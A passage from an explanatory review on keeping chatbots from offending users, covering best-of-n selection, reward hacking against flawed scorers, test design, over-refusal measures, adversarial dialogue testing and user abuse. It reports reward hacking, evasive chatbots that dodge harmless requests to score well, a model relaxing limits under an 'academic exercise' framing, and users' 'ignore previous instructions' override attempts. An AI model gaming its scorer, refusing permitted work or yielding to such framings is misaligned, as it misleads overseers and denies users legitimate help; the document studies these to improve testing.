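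An invented example shows how such a bias interacts with the number of drafts. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's drafts are evasive, with a quality of 0.2, and the scorer ranks them above everything else. The quality of the other drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer ranks those perfectly. The best of *n* evenly spread values averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the selected reply has an expected quality of

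$$0.95^n \cdot \frac{n}{n+1} + (1 - 0.95^n) \cdot 0.2$$

| Drafts | Chance of sending an evasive reply | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.69 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.53 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.23 |

Quality peaks at five drafts, and with 64 the system does worse than with one. Yet this scorer ranks about 92% of pairs correctly, so it would do well on an ordinary test. Its fault affects only the top 5% of scores, and a small batch often has no drafts that score that high. More generally, Gui and colleagues show that the result of best-of-*n* depends mainly on the top 1/*n* of scores, so a developer who tests with eight drafts can easily miss a fault that appears with 500.

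### How far selection moves the chatbot

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the replies that the system sends and those that the chatbot would send without selection. To calculate it, rank all possible replies by score and let *u* be a reply's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while the best of *n* drafts has the density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore

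$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.64 for four drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

The formula is accurate only if no two replies have the same score and the chatbot is unlikely to draft the same reply twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that in general it is only an upper bound. If a chatbot has two possible replies, each with probability 1/2, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many drafts the system compares. The formula probably overstates the divergence for a chatbot that responds to abuse with a few stock sentences.

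The KL divergence doesn't show whether offensive replies have become rarer, because its formula depends only on the number of drafts. In the earlier example, where 90% of drafts were offensive, choosing from eight with a perfect scorer cut the failure rate to 43%. A scorer that ranked replies alphabetically would leave it at about 90%, but the formula gives 1.20 in both cases.

However, best-of-*n* limits how much damage a bad scorer can do. It can't make any reply more than *n* times as likely as before, because the reply has to be among the *n* drafts. If one draft in 10,000 contains a certain slur, a system that chooses from 16 drafts sends the slur in at most 16 of 10,000 replies, even if the scorer always ranks it first. Retraining has no such limit and can make a rare reply common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes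 that, under certain assumptions about the rewards, best-of-*n* avoids the severe failures that heavy tails can cause in training with a KL penalty.

A threshold filter changes the chatbot's replies more selectively than best-of-*n*. If a fraction *w* of drafts passes and the system keeps drafting until one does, Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is log(1/*w*). That is 0.01 for a friendly message where 99% of drafts pass and 2.30 for a hostile one where 10% pass. Best-of-16 moves the replies to both messages by up to 1.84, even though the replies to the friendly one needed almost no fixing. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-*n* wins more comparisons than a filter at the same KL divergence, but they used the reward model's own scores to pick the winners, so the result assumes a perfect scorer.

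### Finding the point where more drafts start to hurt

Khalaf and colleagues formally define selecting too hard, which they call inference-time reward hacking. Their definition covers any selection method with a setting, such as *n*, that raises both the average score and the KL divergence when increased. Hacking occurs when raising the setting beyond some value lowers the true reward below its level at that value, while the score and the divergence keep increasing. They call the point where the decline begins the hacking threshold, which is five drafts in the example with evasive replies.

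Their main theorem states that as *n* grows, the average true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, suppose a reply is good only if its score falls between the median and the 90th percentile or in the top 0.01%. The chance of sending a good reply is then 40% with one draft, 60% with three, 1% with 50 and almost 100% with 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again.

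Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version of this claim. The curve of average quality against *n* can't change direction more times than the curve of average quality against score percentile. If quality rises with the score and then falls among the highest scores, as it does with the evasive replies, the best-of-*n* curve has at most one peak.

A single peak makes the best number of drafts easy to find. The tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, HedgeTune, uses a sample of replies with both the scorer's score and a trusted judgement of quality. If *r*(*u*) is the average quality at score percentile *u*, the method solves

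$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \log u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

The left side is the rate at which expected quality changes with *n*, so it is zero at the peak. The trusted judgements can come from people or from a model that takes too much compute to run on every reply. For offensive dialogue, the sample would need many hostile messages, because a value of *n* that suits friendly conversation could be far too small for them.

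The developer can instead keep many drafts and select less strictly. Soft best-of-*n* picks draft *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

If λ is zero, the choice is random, and if λ is very large, the choice is almost always the top-scoring draft. Khalaf and colleagues tune λ the same way they tune *n*, although their theorem doesn't guarantee a single peak for this method. Soft selection sometimes sends a low-scoring draft, which may be an insult, so a developer who uses it should first remove such drafts with a threshold filter.

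### Evidence from general chat, mathematics and code

The experiments that tested large numbers of drafts did not measure offensiveness. Khalaf and colleagues first generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and deliberately reversed the scorer's ranking among the best ones. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-*n* with a well-chosen λ still beat ordinary best-of-*n* by about 10%, starting at around 50 drafts. They measured this by how often the selected summary was at least 10% better than a random one.

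They then used scorers with natural faults, on 800 general instructions with 12,600 replies each. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as the truth and trained small scorers of 44 million parameters to imitate them. As the number of candidates grew, quality rose and then fell in some runs and fell from the start in others. The rise and fall was more pronounced when they had flipped a quarter of the training labels or used less training data. With a tuned λ, soft selection reached the peak and then stayed nearly level. These scorers were very weak, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a good one would fail.

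Gui and colleagues found fewer failures with stronger reward models and fewer candidate answers. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and code, with 32 answers to each question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving code. Eurus-RM-7B's accuracy peaked with two answers to choose from and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three other models did worse than a random choice with as few as two programs to choose from, and one of them, InternLM2-7B, had lost 17.1 points by 32.

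The researchers also tested reward models without the question. On a set of mathematics problems, a reward model called Tulu did best with 64 drafts when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answer, it did best with four, and accuracy fell by 6.0 points between four and 256 drafts. The unfamiliar format probably caused part of this failure, because the researchers found no significant decline when they kept the usual conversation format and only masked the question. The result is therefore weaker evidence for giving a reward model the user's message than the 6.0-point drop suggests.

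Developers would like to detect this danger without judging any replies. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes using each prompt's scores to estimate how heavy their upper tail is, then selecting boldly if it is light and cautiously if it is heavy. The method improved results on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Gui and colleagues didn't test it, but they found that a simpler measure, the spread of the highest scores, did worse than chance at predicting where limiting the number of drafts would help. Scores alone don't show whether the highest-scoring replies are good. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help about as well as their own measure of quality among the top scores, so a standard test of a scorer is still useful.

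### How selection can be optimal and still fail

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is as good as any method that uses only drafts and their scores, up to a logarithmic factor. They judge a method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its reply is truly better than one from the original chatbot. If the scorer ranks a share ε of pairs wrongly, best-of-*n* falls short of an ideal policy π* by at most about

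$$n\, \varepsilon \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \sum_y \left[\pi^*(y) - M \pi_0(y)\right]_+, \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

Here π₀ is the original chatbot, and the plus sign means that negative terms count as zero. The first part grows with *n* because more drafts give the scorer more chances to pick a reply it overrates. The second part shrinks with *n* because the system becomes more likely to draft the good replies that π* would give. The best *n* balances these two effects.

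This result is compatible with Khalaf and colleagues' finding, because a method that works well with the right number of drafts can still work badly with too many. Sriraman and Block stress that best-of-*n* is still vulnerable to reward hacking when *n* is large.

Their result differs from earlier work they discuss by Huang and colleagues, who found best-of-*n* suboptimal, because that work measured expected reward rather than win rate. A very bad reply that happens to score well can lower the average reward a lot, but it loses only one comparison, just as a slightly dull reply does. Win rate is therefore a lenient measure for a system that must avoid serious abuse. If every reply counts as either offensive or acceptable, the two measures agree apart from a constant factor. The theorem then applies to the offence rate too, although a mild jibe counts as much as a threat.

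Sriraman and Block also propose a way to keep extra drafts from making replies worse. The system drafts many replies and sends a random one from the top-scoring 1/*M*, with *M* fixed in advance. In the example with evasive replies, when the system picks from the top quarter, expected quality approaches 0.76 as the number of drafts grows. Ordinary best-of-*n* peaks at 0.69 and falls to 0.23 with 64 drafts.

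The same rule works badly on hostile messages. If 90% of drafts are offensive, only 10 of the top 25 in every 100 can be clean, even with a perfect scorer, so 60% of the replies sent are offensive. Ordinary best-of-64 with that scorer would send an offensive reply about 0.1% of the time. Cautious selection protects against a bad scorer but loses some of the benefit of a good one, especially when good drafts are rare.

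### Penalising unfamiliar replies

*From Curiosity to Caution* tries to correct the scores instead of limiting the selection. The idea is that a scorer is least reliable on replies unlike those it has seen before. The researchers train a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation *T* of a reply, using ordinary replies from the chatbot. On an unusual reply, the prediction *P* tends to be poor, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system picks the draft with the highest corrected score:

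$$s'(x, y) = s(x, y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y) \rVert^2$$

The table shows the share of correct answers on school mathematics, harder mathematics and a varied set of reasoning problems. "Peak" is the highest share reached with any number of drafts up to 512.

| Selection by | School maths, peak and at 512 | Harder maths, peak and at 512 | Reasoning, peak and at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
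| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on school mathematics, the source of the network's training examples. On the other two sets, the system did better when it chose answers by familiarity alone, without the score. The scorer could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while familiarity at least favored answers in the usual format.

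The corrected score beat even the peak of ordinary best-of-*n*. This is compatible with Sriraman and Block's claim that best-of-*n* is optimal, because they compare only methods that use nothing beyond drafts and scores, and they consider the worst errors a scorer of a given accuracy could make. The penalty also uses the scorer's internal representations, and real errors are often easier to detect than the worst possible ones.

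The researchers expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning tasks. It may not work unchanged for offensive dialogue. Evasive replies are among a chatbot's most familiar, so the penalty wouldn't reduce a scorer's bias toward them. If most drafts answering a hostile message are offensive, a thoughtful objection is unusual, and a network trained on those drafts would penalise it. Training the network on good replies to hostile users might solve this.

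### Choosing replies that keep users talking

An older experiment did measure something close to offensiveness. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot had given to the public. They looked at what the user did after each reply, such as writing a long answer or leaving, rather than asking people to rate the replies. They then trained classifiers to predict these reactions from the conversation and the chatbot's reply. For each new message, the system drafted 20 replies and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of the desired reaction.

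Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 labelled replies as controversial or unfriendly. The lead in the table is the share of comparisons the selected replies won minus the share they lost.

| Reaction the system tried to get | Lead in comparisons | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any answer | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
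| An answer of at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A positive answer of at least five words | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful answer of at least five words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Trying to keep the user talking made the chatbot more controversial or less friendly, possibly because people tend to respond to provocation. Trying to please the user had the opposite effect. GPT-3.5's labels matched the researchers' labels more than 90% of the time. But the percentages appear to come from 200 replies per method, so the rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0% to 12.5% is about seven replies. That rise could be due to chance, while the rise in controversial replies is better supported.

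The researchers always used 20 drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how offence changes with *n*. The problem it shows is separate from noise in the scorer, because even a perfect prediction of whether the user will answer would favor provocative replies. A better classifier would find those replies more reliably. A comparison of overall quality would not have revealed the problem. When the system aimed for long answers, crowdworkers preferred its replies by 12 points, the largest lead of any method, although more of those replies were unfriendly.

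## How are these systems tested, and what do the results show?

A system can offend people even if its scorer does well on labelled examples, because the outcome also depends on the drafts, the threshold, the fallback reply and the users. To test the whole system, a developer sends it messages with every filter running and judges the replies that users would receive. The result depends heavily on which messages the developer sends and what counts as a failure.

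### Offence rates and worst cases

The simplest measure is the offence rate, the share of replies to a given set of messages that people or a classifier judge offensive. The rate means little unless the messages are also described. For example, Xu and colleagues' polite chatbot did well in friendly conversations but failed in nearly half of the hostile dialogues.

An improvement on ordinary messages may not carry over to hostile ones. Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller chatbot whose style they could set. On Reddit conversations, a classifier flagged 3.8% of its replies in the "calm" style and 16.1% with no style set. The calm style made no useful difference in the hostile dialogues, where people accepted 60.0% of the calm replies and 62.2% of the others.

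An offence rate usually comes from one reply per message, but a user can ask again. A worst-case measure draws *k* replies to each message and counts a failure if any of them is offensive. If each reply to a message is offensive with probability *p*, the chance of failure is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose two chatbots have an offence rate of 1%. One insults the user in 1% of its replies whatever the message, and the other always insults the user on 1% of messages and never on the rest. With 25 replies per message, the first gives at least one insult on 22% of messages, while the second still does so on 1%. A user could get an insult from the first chatbot by resending almost any message enough times. The second has a small number of triggers that its developer could find and fix.

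A developer who has already drawn *m* replies to a message, *c* of them offensive, can estimate the worst case for a smaller *k* without drawing more:

$$1 - \binom{m - c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

If two of 50 replies are offensive, there is a 36% chance that a random ten of them include at least one.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its pre-release tests of that model, applies a worst-case measure to conversations. An automated attacker gets *n* attempts to get harmful help from the model, and the model passes only if it stays safe in all of them.

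### Word overlap and human ratings

Researchers also need to know whether the replies are good. An easy way to check is to compare each one with a reference reply that a person wrote to the same message. BLEU and word-overlap F1 both do this. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply.

These scores can reward the wrong reply. Suppose a person wrote "That isn't fair to the people who live there" as the reference reply to the user who called everyone from the next valley a born thief. The chatbot reply "That is fair, the people who live there steal" shares seven of its nine words with this reference and gets an F1 of 0.78, while "I don't agree, most of them are honest" shares none and gets zero.

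Word overlap also failed to detect a duller chatbot. When Xu and colleagues trained their chatbot to apologise for not knowing what to say, its word-overlap F1 on friendly conversations rose slightly, from 0.182 to 0.189. But when the researchers showed crowdworkers a conversation with each chatbot and asked which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time, the workers chose the original 60% of the time.

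Human ratings are the better evidence of quality, but they cost more, and their results depend on the question asked. Crowdworkers who choose between whole conversations may barely notice one bad reply, so Xu and colleagues had other workers judge safety one reply at a time.

### How an evasive chatbot gets the best score

A chatbot that answers every message with "I'm not sure what to say" will almost never offend anyone. To detect this evasion, a developer can add harmless messages to the test and measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of those messages that the chatbot refuses or dodges. In the following invented example, each chatbot receives 100 hostile messages and 100 harmless ones.

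| Chatbot | Offensive replies to hostile messages | Harmless messages refused or dodged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 0 |
| Filtered | 6 | 3 |
| Always evasive | 0 | 100 |

An evasive chatbot has the lowest offence rate but is useless, so tests should also include harmless messages. Some of these should resemble offensive ones, such as a question about the history of a slur, because a crude filter is most likely to block those.

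Xu and colleagues produced a chatbot close to this extreme. They trained it from the start on data in which they had replaced unsafe replies with a change of subject. On Reddit conversations it changed the subject 97.2% of the time, and the classifier flagged 0.1% of its replies, the lowest rate of any chatbot in the comparison. It changed the subject about three times as often as the training data would justify.

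A version of this chatbot that learned to change the subject only in later training was safer under provocation. In the hostile dialogues, people accepted 75.6% of that version's replies, compared with 68.3% of this chatbot's. The classifier had flagged more of that version's replies on Reddit (0.9%), so the automatic test ranked the two in the wrong order.

The engagement test did not reveal the problem either. Workers preferred the evasive chatbot to the original 45% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. But they were comparing friendly conversations, in which the evasive chatbot never changed the subject. A developer who measures safety on difficult messages and quality on easy ones can therefore fail to notice that a chatbot avoids every difficult conversation.

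### The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue test

Xu and colleagues built their hostile dialogues by paying crowdworkers to provoke chatbots. Each dialogue had 14 messages, and the worker wrote first. The worker had to talk naturally while trying to make the chatbot say something unsafe. After each chatbot reply, the worker marked it as safe or estimated how much of the population would find it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels.

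The researchers collected 5,784 dialogues containing 78,874 messages. Annotators judged about 40% of the messages offensive, and chatbots had written a third of those. Assuming the chatbots wrote half of all messages, about a quarter of their replies were offensive. The offensive messages from the workers who chatted with them were mostly hate speech, personal attacks and less explicit remarks without profanity.

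In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15% with each message, so they were about five times as high at the end of a dialogue as at the first reply. A test that stops after one message would therefore miss much of the offensive behavior. The researchers think the workers were discovering the weaknesses of the particular chatbot they faced. Workers also improved from one dialogue to the next, and those who succeeded early were more likely to continue.

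The researchers compared the chatbots on 180 dialogues that none of the chatbots had trained on. Each chatbot wrote the next reply, and three people judged each reply. The table shows the results for the original chatbot, the version with safety training built in, and two versions with a separate filter. The last column shows how often workers preferred each version to the original in friendly conversation.

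| Chatbot | Acceptable | Unsafe to under 10% of people | Unsafe to under half | Unsafe to most | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unfiltered | 55.0% | 18.3% | 14.4% | 12.2% | – |
| Baked-in safety | 75.6% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 46% |
| Standard filter | 87.2% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 45% |
| Filter trained on hostile dialogues | 94.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 47% |

The best filter in the table reduced the number of replies that most people would find unsafe from 22 to one. This is a large effect, even with only 180 dialogues. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, adding a filter for sensitive topics gave a further improvement of only four replies, which could be due to chance.

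None of the preferences in the last column is statistically significant. The experiment could still have missed a modest drop in preference due to filtering, because even a split of 45% to 55% was not significant.

The best filter also had an advantage because its classifier was trained on dialogues collected in the same way as the test dialogues. On this kind of dialogue, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.81, compared with about 0.61 for the researchers' classifiers without that training. A version given only the latest message reached 0.78. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on examples of people provoking chatbots, and a smaller part from using the earlier messages.

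The chatbots tested date from 2020 and had at most a few billion parameters, so their failure rates can't be used to judge current assistants. The method would also be limited with newer chatbots, because the test dialogues were attacks on earlier ones and the user in them can't react to what the chatbot being tested writes.

Developers still use human testers, but language models now play the hostile user in routine tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in which experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model writes that user's messages. The simulated user can change tactics in response to each reply, and the developer can run the same scenario many times. However, a Claude model may overlook the same provocations as the Claude model it is testing. OpenAI guards against a related problem in its tests of GPT-6 Astra by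 including attackers that it didn't use to generate the training data.

### When the scorer grades its own choices

If the same scorer chooses the replies and then grades them, the test is circular, because any offensive reply it misses passes the filter and then counts as a success. Xu and colleagues point out that a chatbot graded by the same classifier that filters it will look perfect, and that grading with a different classifier helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

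If a chatbot drafts offensive replies to 450 of 1,000 hostile messages and a filter replaces 80% of those drafts with a fallback reply, 90 offensive replies remain, and the true offence rate is 9%. Assuming the grader never flags a clean reply, the measured rate depends on how many of those 90 it flags.

| Grader | Share of the 90 it catches | Measured offence rate |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's own scorer | 0% | 0% |
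| A scorer with similar blind spots | 20% | 1.8% |
| A scorer with independent errors | 80% | 7.2% |

Retraining can widen the gap, because the chatbot may learn to write more of whatever the scorer misses. The 4.9% that Villate-Castillo and colleagues reported may therefore be too low.

The problem goes well beyond single experiments. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API. Of these, 83 tested the API itself, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, 29 used it to filter training text, and 18 were critiques.

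One criticism is that testing is circular for some of the field's most influential datasets. Researchers label text with the Perspective toxicity classifier, train models on those labels, and then grade the models with Perspective or on benchmarks that it labelled. Suppose a developer uses Perspective to filter the training text, and it wrongly removes many harmless comments in African American English. The resulting model rarely writes in that dialect. When Perspective then grades the model, it flags little, and the model's narrower range of language looks like an improvement in safety.

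### Perspective's changes and closure

Perspective also changed over time. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, retrained the model without letting users keep using an earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Pozzobon and colleagues, who used a later version to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used set of openings for language models to continue. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic openings by 49%, from roughly 20,000 to 10,000. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark.

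A paper that compared new scores for its own model with published scores for an older one could therefore report an improvement caused by a change in the scorer. Comparisons are more reliable when researchers score all the models at the same time, though another version of Perspective might rank them differently.

Perspective is poorly suited to scoring chatbots for two other reasons. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, about 85 words in English, so an insult at the end of a long reply does not affect the score. Jigsaw also defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition may not cover a chatbot's polite agreement with a bigoted user, which may well make the user stay.

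Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw won't help users move directly to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to score new replies on the old scale, rerun the published scores to check them, or exactly rebuild the reward model of Villate-Castillo and colleagues, which relies on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new scorer with the old one. But those scores are a snapshot and don't show what earlier versions of Perspective produced.

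No existing tool is a straightforward replacement for Jigsaw's. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published, so it reflects the same concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model without changing the name users call it by, as Jigsaw did. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a downloadable guard model and recording its version and the written policy they give it. For new tests, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a downloadable classifier with calibrated scores reported alongside them.

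### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, on single messages covering 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. It measured how often the model avoided helping with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The table compares four models, both with no added instructions and with the instructions they receive on claude.ai.

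| Model | Harmless replies, no instructions | Harmless replies, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no instructions | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The instructions cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47% but slightly increased its refusals. Such a large drop in harmful replies is a good reason to test the system that people actually use. Whether the instructions are worthwhile depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. They prevent about 49 harmful replies for every 1,000 harmful requests and cause 340 wrongful refusals for every 100,000 harmless requests on sensitive topics. More refusals don't always make a model safer. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused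 more harmless requests than Fable 5.1 did but was no safer.

These averages include topics such as illegal drugs and don't isolate hateful replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives separate scores for hate and extremism. The prompts come from difficult conversations in real use, and a reply passes if it doesn't break the relevant policy.

| Model | Hate | Extremism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 100% | 92.5% |
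| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 98.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 96.5% | 92.5% |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in either category between the August models and the June update. The hate scores match zero, one or two failures on 57 prompts. If the test was that small, a model with a perfect score could still fail on about 5% of prompts of this kind. OpenAI chose prompts that its existing models handled badly and ran the test without its usual filters, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

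The scores don't cover ordinary rudeness, because a chatbot that calls a user an idiot may not break a policy on hate.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI plotted safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and reported that the model improved on its predecessors in both. The company also looked for excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. A count of refusals would miss these, because a chatbot can answer a harmless question about a slur and still lecture the user for asking.

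Longer conversations are still harder to handle. Reviewers at Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and that it was slightly more willing than an earlier model to speak as an extremist when the user called it an academic exercise. The clearest figures are for self-harm, which is a different problem from offensive talk. Without added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% (±14 points) of simulated conversations.

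Part of that drop occurs because one bad reply makes the whole conversation fail. If every reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being acceptable, a conversation with ten replies would pass 93% of the time. The rest probably comes from harder scenarios, different grading and the persistence of the simulated user. With the claude.ai instructions, the share of appropriate conversations rose to 94%.

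Companies are also hard to compare when some score single replies and others score whole conversations. In its own simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm, OpenAI reports the share of replies that are acceptable. A chatbot with 98% acceptable replies could have only 82% acceptable conversations if each conversation has ten replies. In *GPT-5.6*, a 2026 review of the company's tests, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, and that many scores can't be compared with earlier ones because the methods changed. The published figures can show whether a company's new model did better than its last one on the same test, but not which company's chatbot is the least offensive.

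### A sound test

To test whether a filter or a retrained chatbot works, a developer should run the old and new systems on the same messages, which neither system saw in training. Cai and colleagues' experiment did not meet this condition. Most of the messages should come from conversations in which a hostile user reacts to the replies over many turns. The developer should also include friendly conversations and harmless messages that look offensive, and report the results for each group separately.

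The grader should be a model that played no part in choosing replies or training the chatbot, and it should read the whole conversation. People should then check a random sample of the replies it flagged and another of the replies it passed. If the grader flags a share *f* of all replies, people judge a share *a* of the flagged replies offensive, and they judge a share *b* of the others offensive, the estimated offence rate is

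$$f a + (1 - f)\, b$$

Suppose the grader flags 3% of replies, and people judge 60% of those and 2% of the rest to be offensive. The estimated rate of offensive replies is then 1.8% + 1.94%, or about 3.7%. Checking only the flagged replies would miss more than half of the offensive ones.

People should rate quality on the hostile conversations as well as the friendly ones, so that a chatbot can't score well by changing the subject when a conversation becomes difficult. The developer can also record whether users repeat the abuse after each kind of reply. The published results should include the number of conversations, the worst case over repeated attempts, and the exact versions of the chatbot, the filter and the grader, so that others can repeat the test.

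## What is a good reply to an offensive user?

A developer can use a scorer to decide which replies to block, but the chatbot still has to send something to a user who insults it. The best reply depends on what the user is doing. Someone who swears after a third wrong answer needs a different reply from someone who makes sexual demands or is testing the chatbot's limits.

### How often users abuse chatbots

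In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), Zeng, Hasan and He searched 777,453 English conversations that people held with 25 language models between April and August 2023. Most of these people were visiting Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. The researchers used a list of text patterns for insults, threats, sexual coercion and attempts to override the model's instructions, along with the harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier.

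The detectors gave the same verdict on about 97.2% of the 1.5 million user messages, but mainly because both passed almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.9721 - 0.9683}{1 - 0.9683} = 0.12$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The detectors disagreed because they detect different things. An order to ignore all previous instructions contains no toxic language, so the classifier doesn't flag it. A request for a racist joke is toxic but doesn't attack the assistant, and the pattern list often misses it.

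A language model then judged samples of the flagged messages to estimate how many really mistreated the assistant.

| Flagged by | Messages | Genuine mistreatment | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,260 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,130 |
| Classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,070 |

The total is about 13,500 messages, or 0.90% of all user messages. Insults and threats are even rarer, because about half of the genuine cases on the pattern list were coercion or sexual solicitation.

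This estimate removes false alarms but doesn't add the cases that both detectors missed. A person who read 29 unflagged messages found four missed cases, using a broad definition of mistreatment. That sample is tiny, but even the low end of its margin of error, 5.5%, would make mistreatment several times as common as 0.90%.

Older studies of voice assistants and customer chats report higher rates of abuse. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) found abuse in about 5% of 600,000 conversations with American customers, most of it sexually explicit, and cites earlier estimates of 11% and 30%. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) reports a rate above 10% for a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa devices. These studies count conversations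 that contain any abuse rather than individual abusive messages, which produces a higher rate for the same user behavior. Alexa's default female voice may also attract sexual remarks, which made up more than half of the offensive messages that Li and colleagues recorded.

The form of abuse changes as a conversation goes on. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the pattern list flagged coercion in 1.14% of opening messages but 0.53% of second ones, which suggests that many users arrive with a prepared attempt to override the model. Insults and threats rose from 0.84% of opening messages to 1.25% of twelfth ones. The rise also appears among conversations that lasted at least twelve messages, so it doesn't come from polite users leaving early. A developer therefore faces some users who came to attack the chatbot and others who lost patience with it.

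### Do apologies make users angrier?

Zeng and colleagues found that 3.16% of messages after an apology were hostile, compared with 1.66% after other replies, even though an apology seems the natural reply to a user who has lost patience. The odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology when the researchers adjusted for refusals, the length of the reply and its place in the conversation, and 1.25 times as high when they also adjusted for whether the user had already been hostile. The same pattern appeared with the moderation classifier and in 20 of the 23 models that the researchers could test separately.

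Across 24 models, the association was reversed, and users were less hostile after replies from the models that apologised more often (correlation −0.47).

Neither result shows what effect an apology has. Chatbots tend to apologise when something has gone wrong, and a failed answer can anger a user with or without an apology. Models also differ in many ways besides how often they apologise. Both associations can arise even if apologies have no effect. Suppose users turn hostile after 5% of failed replies and 1% of successful ones, whatever the wording. Chatbot A apologises for every failure, and chatbot B for one failure in four.

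| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fail | 20% | 40% |
| Replies that apologise | 20% | 10% |
| Hostility after an apology | 5% | 5% |
| Hostility after other replies | 1% | 2.3% |
| Hostility overall | 1.8% | 2.6% |

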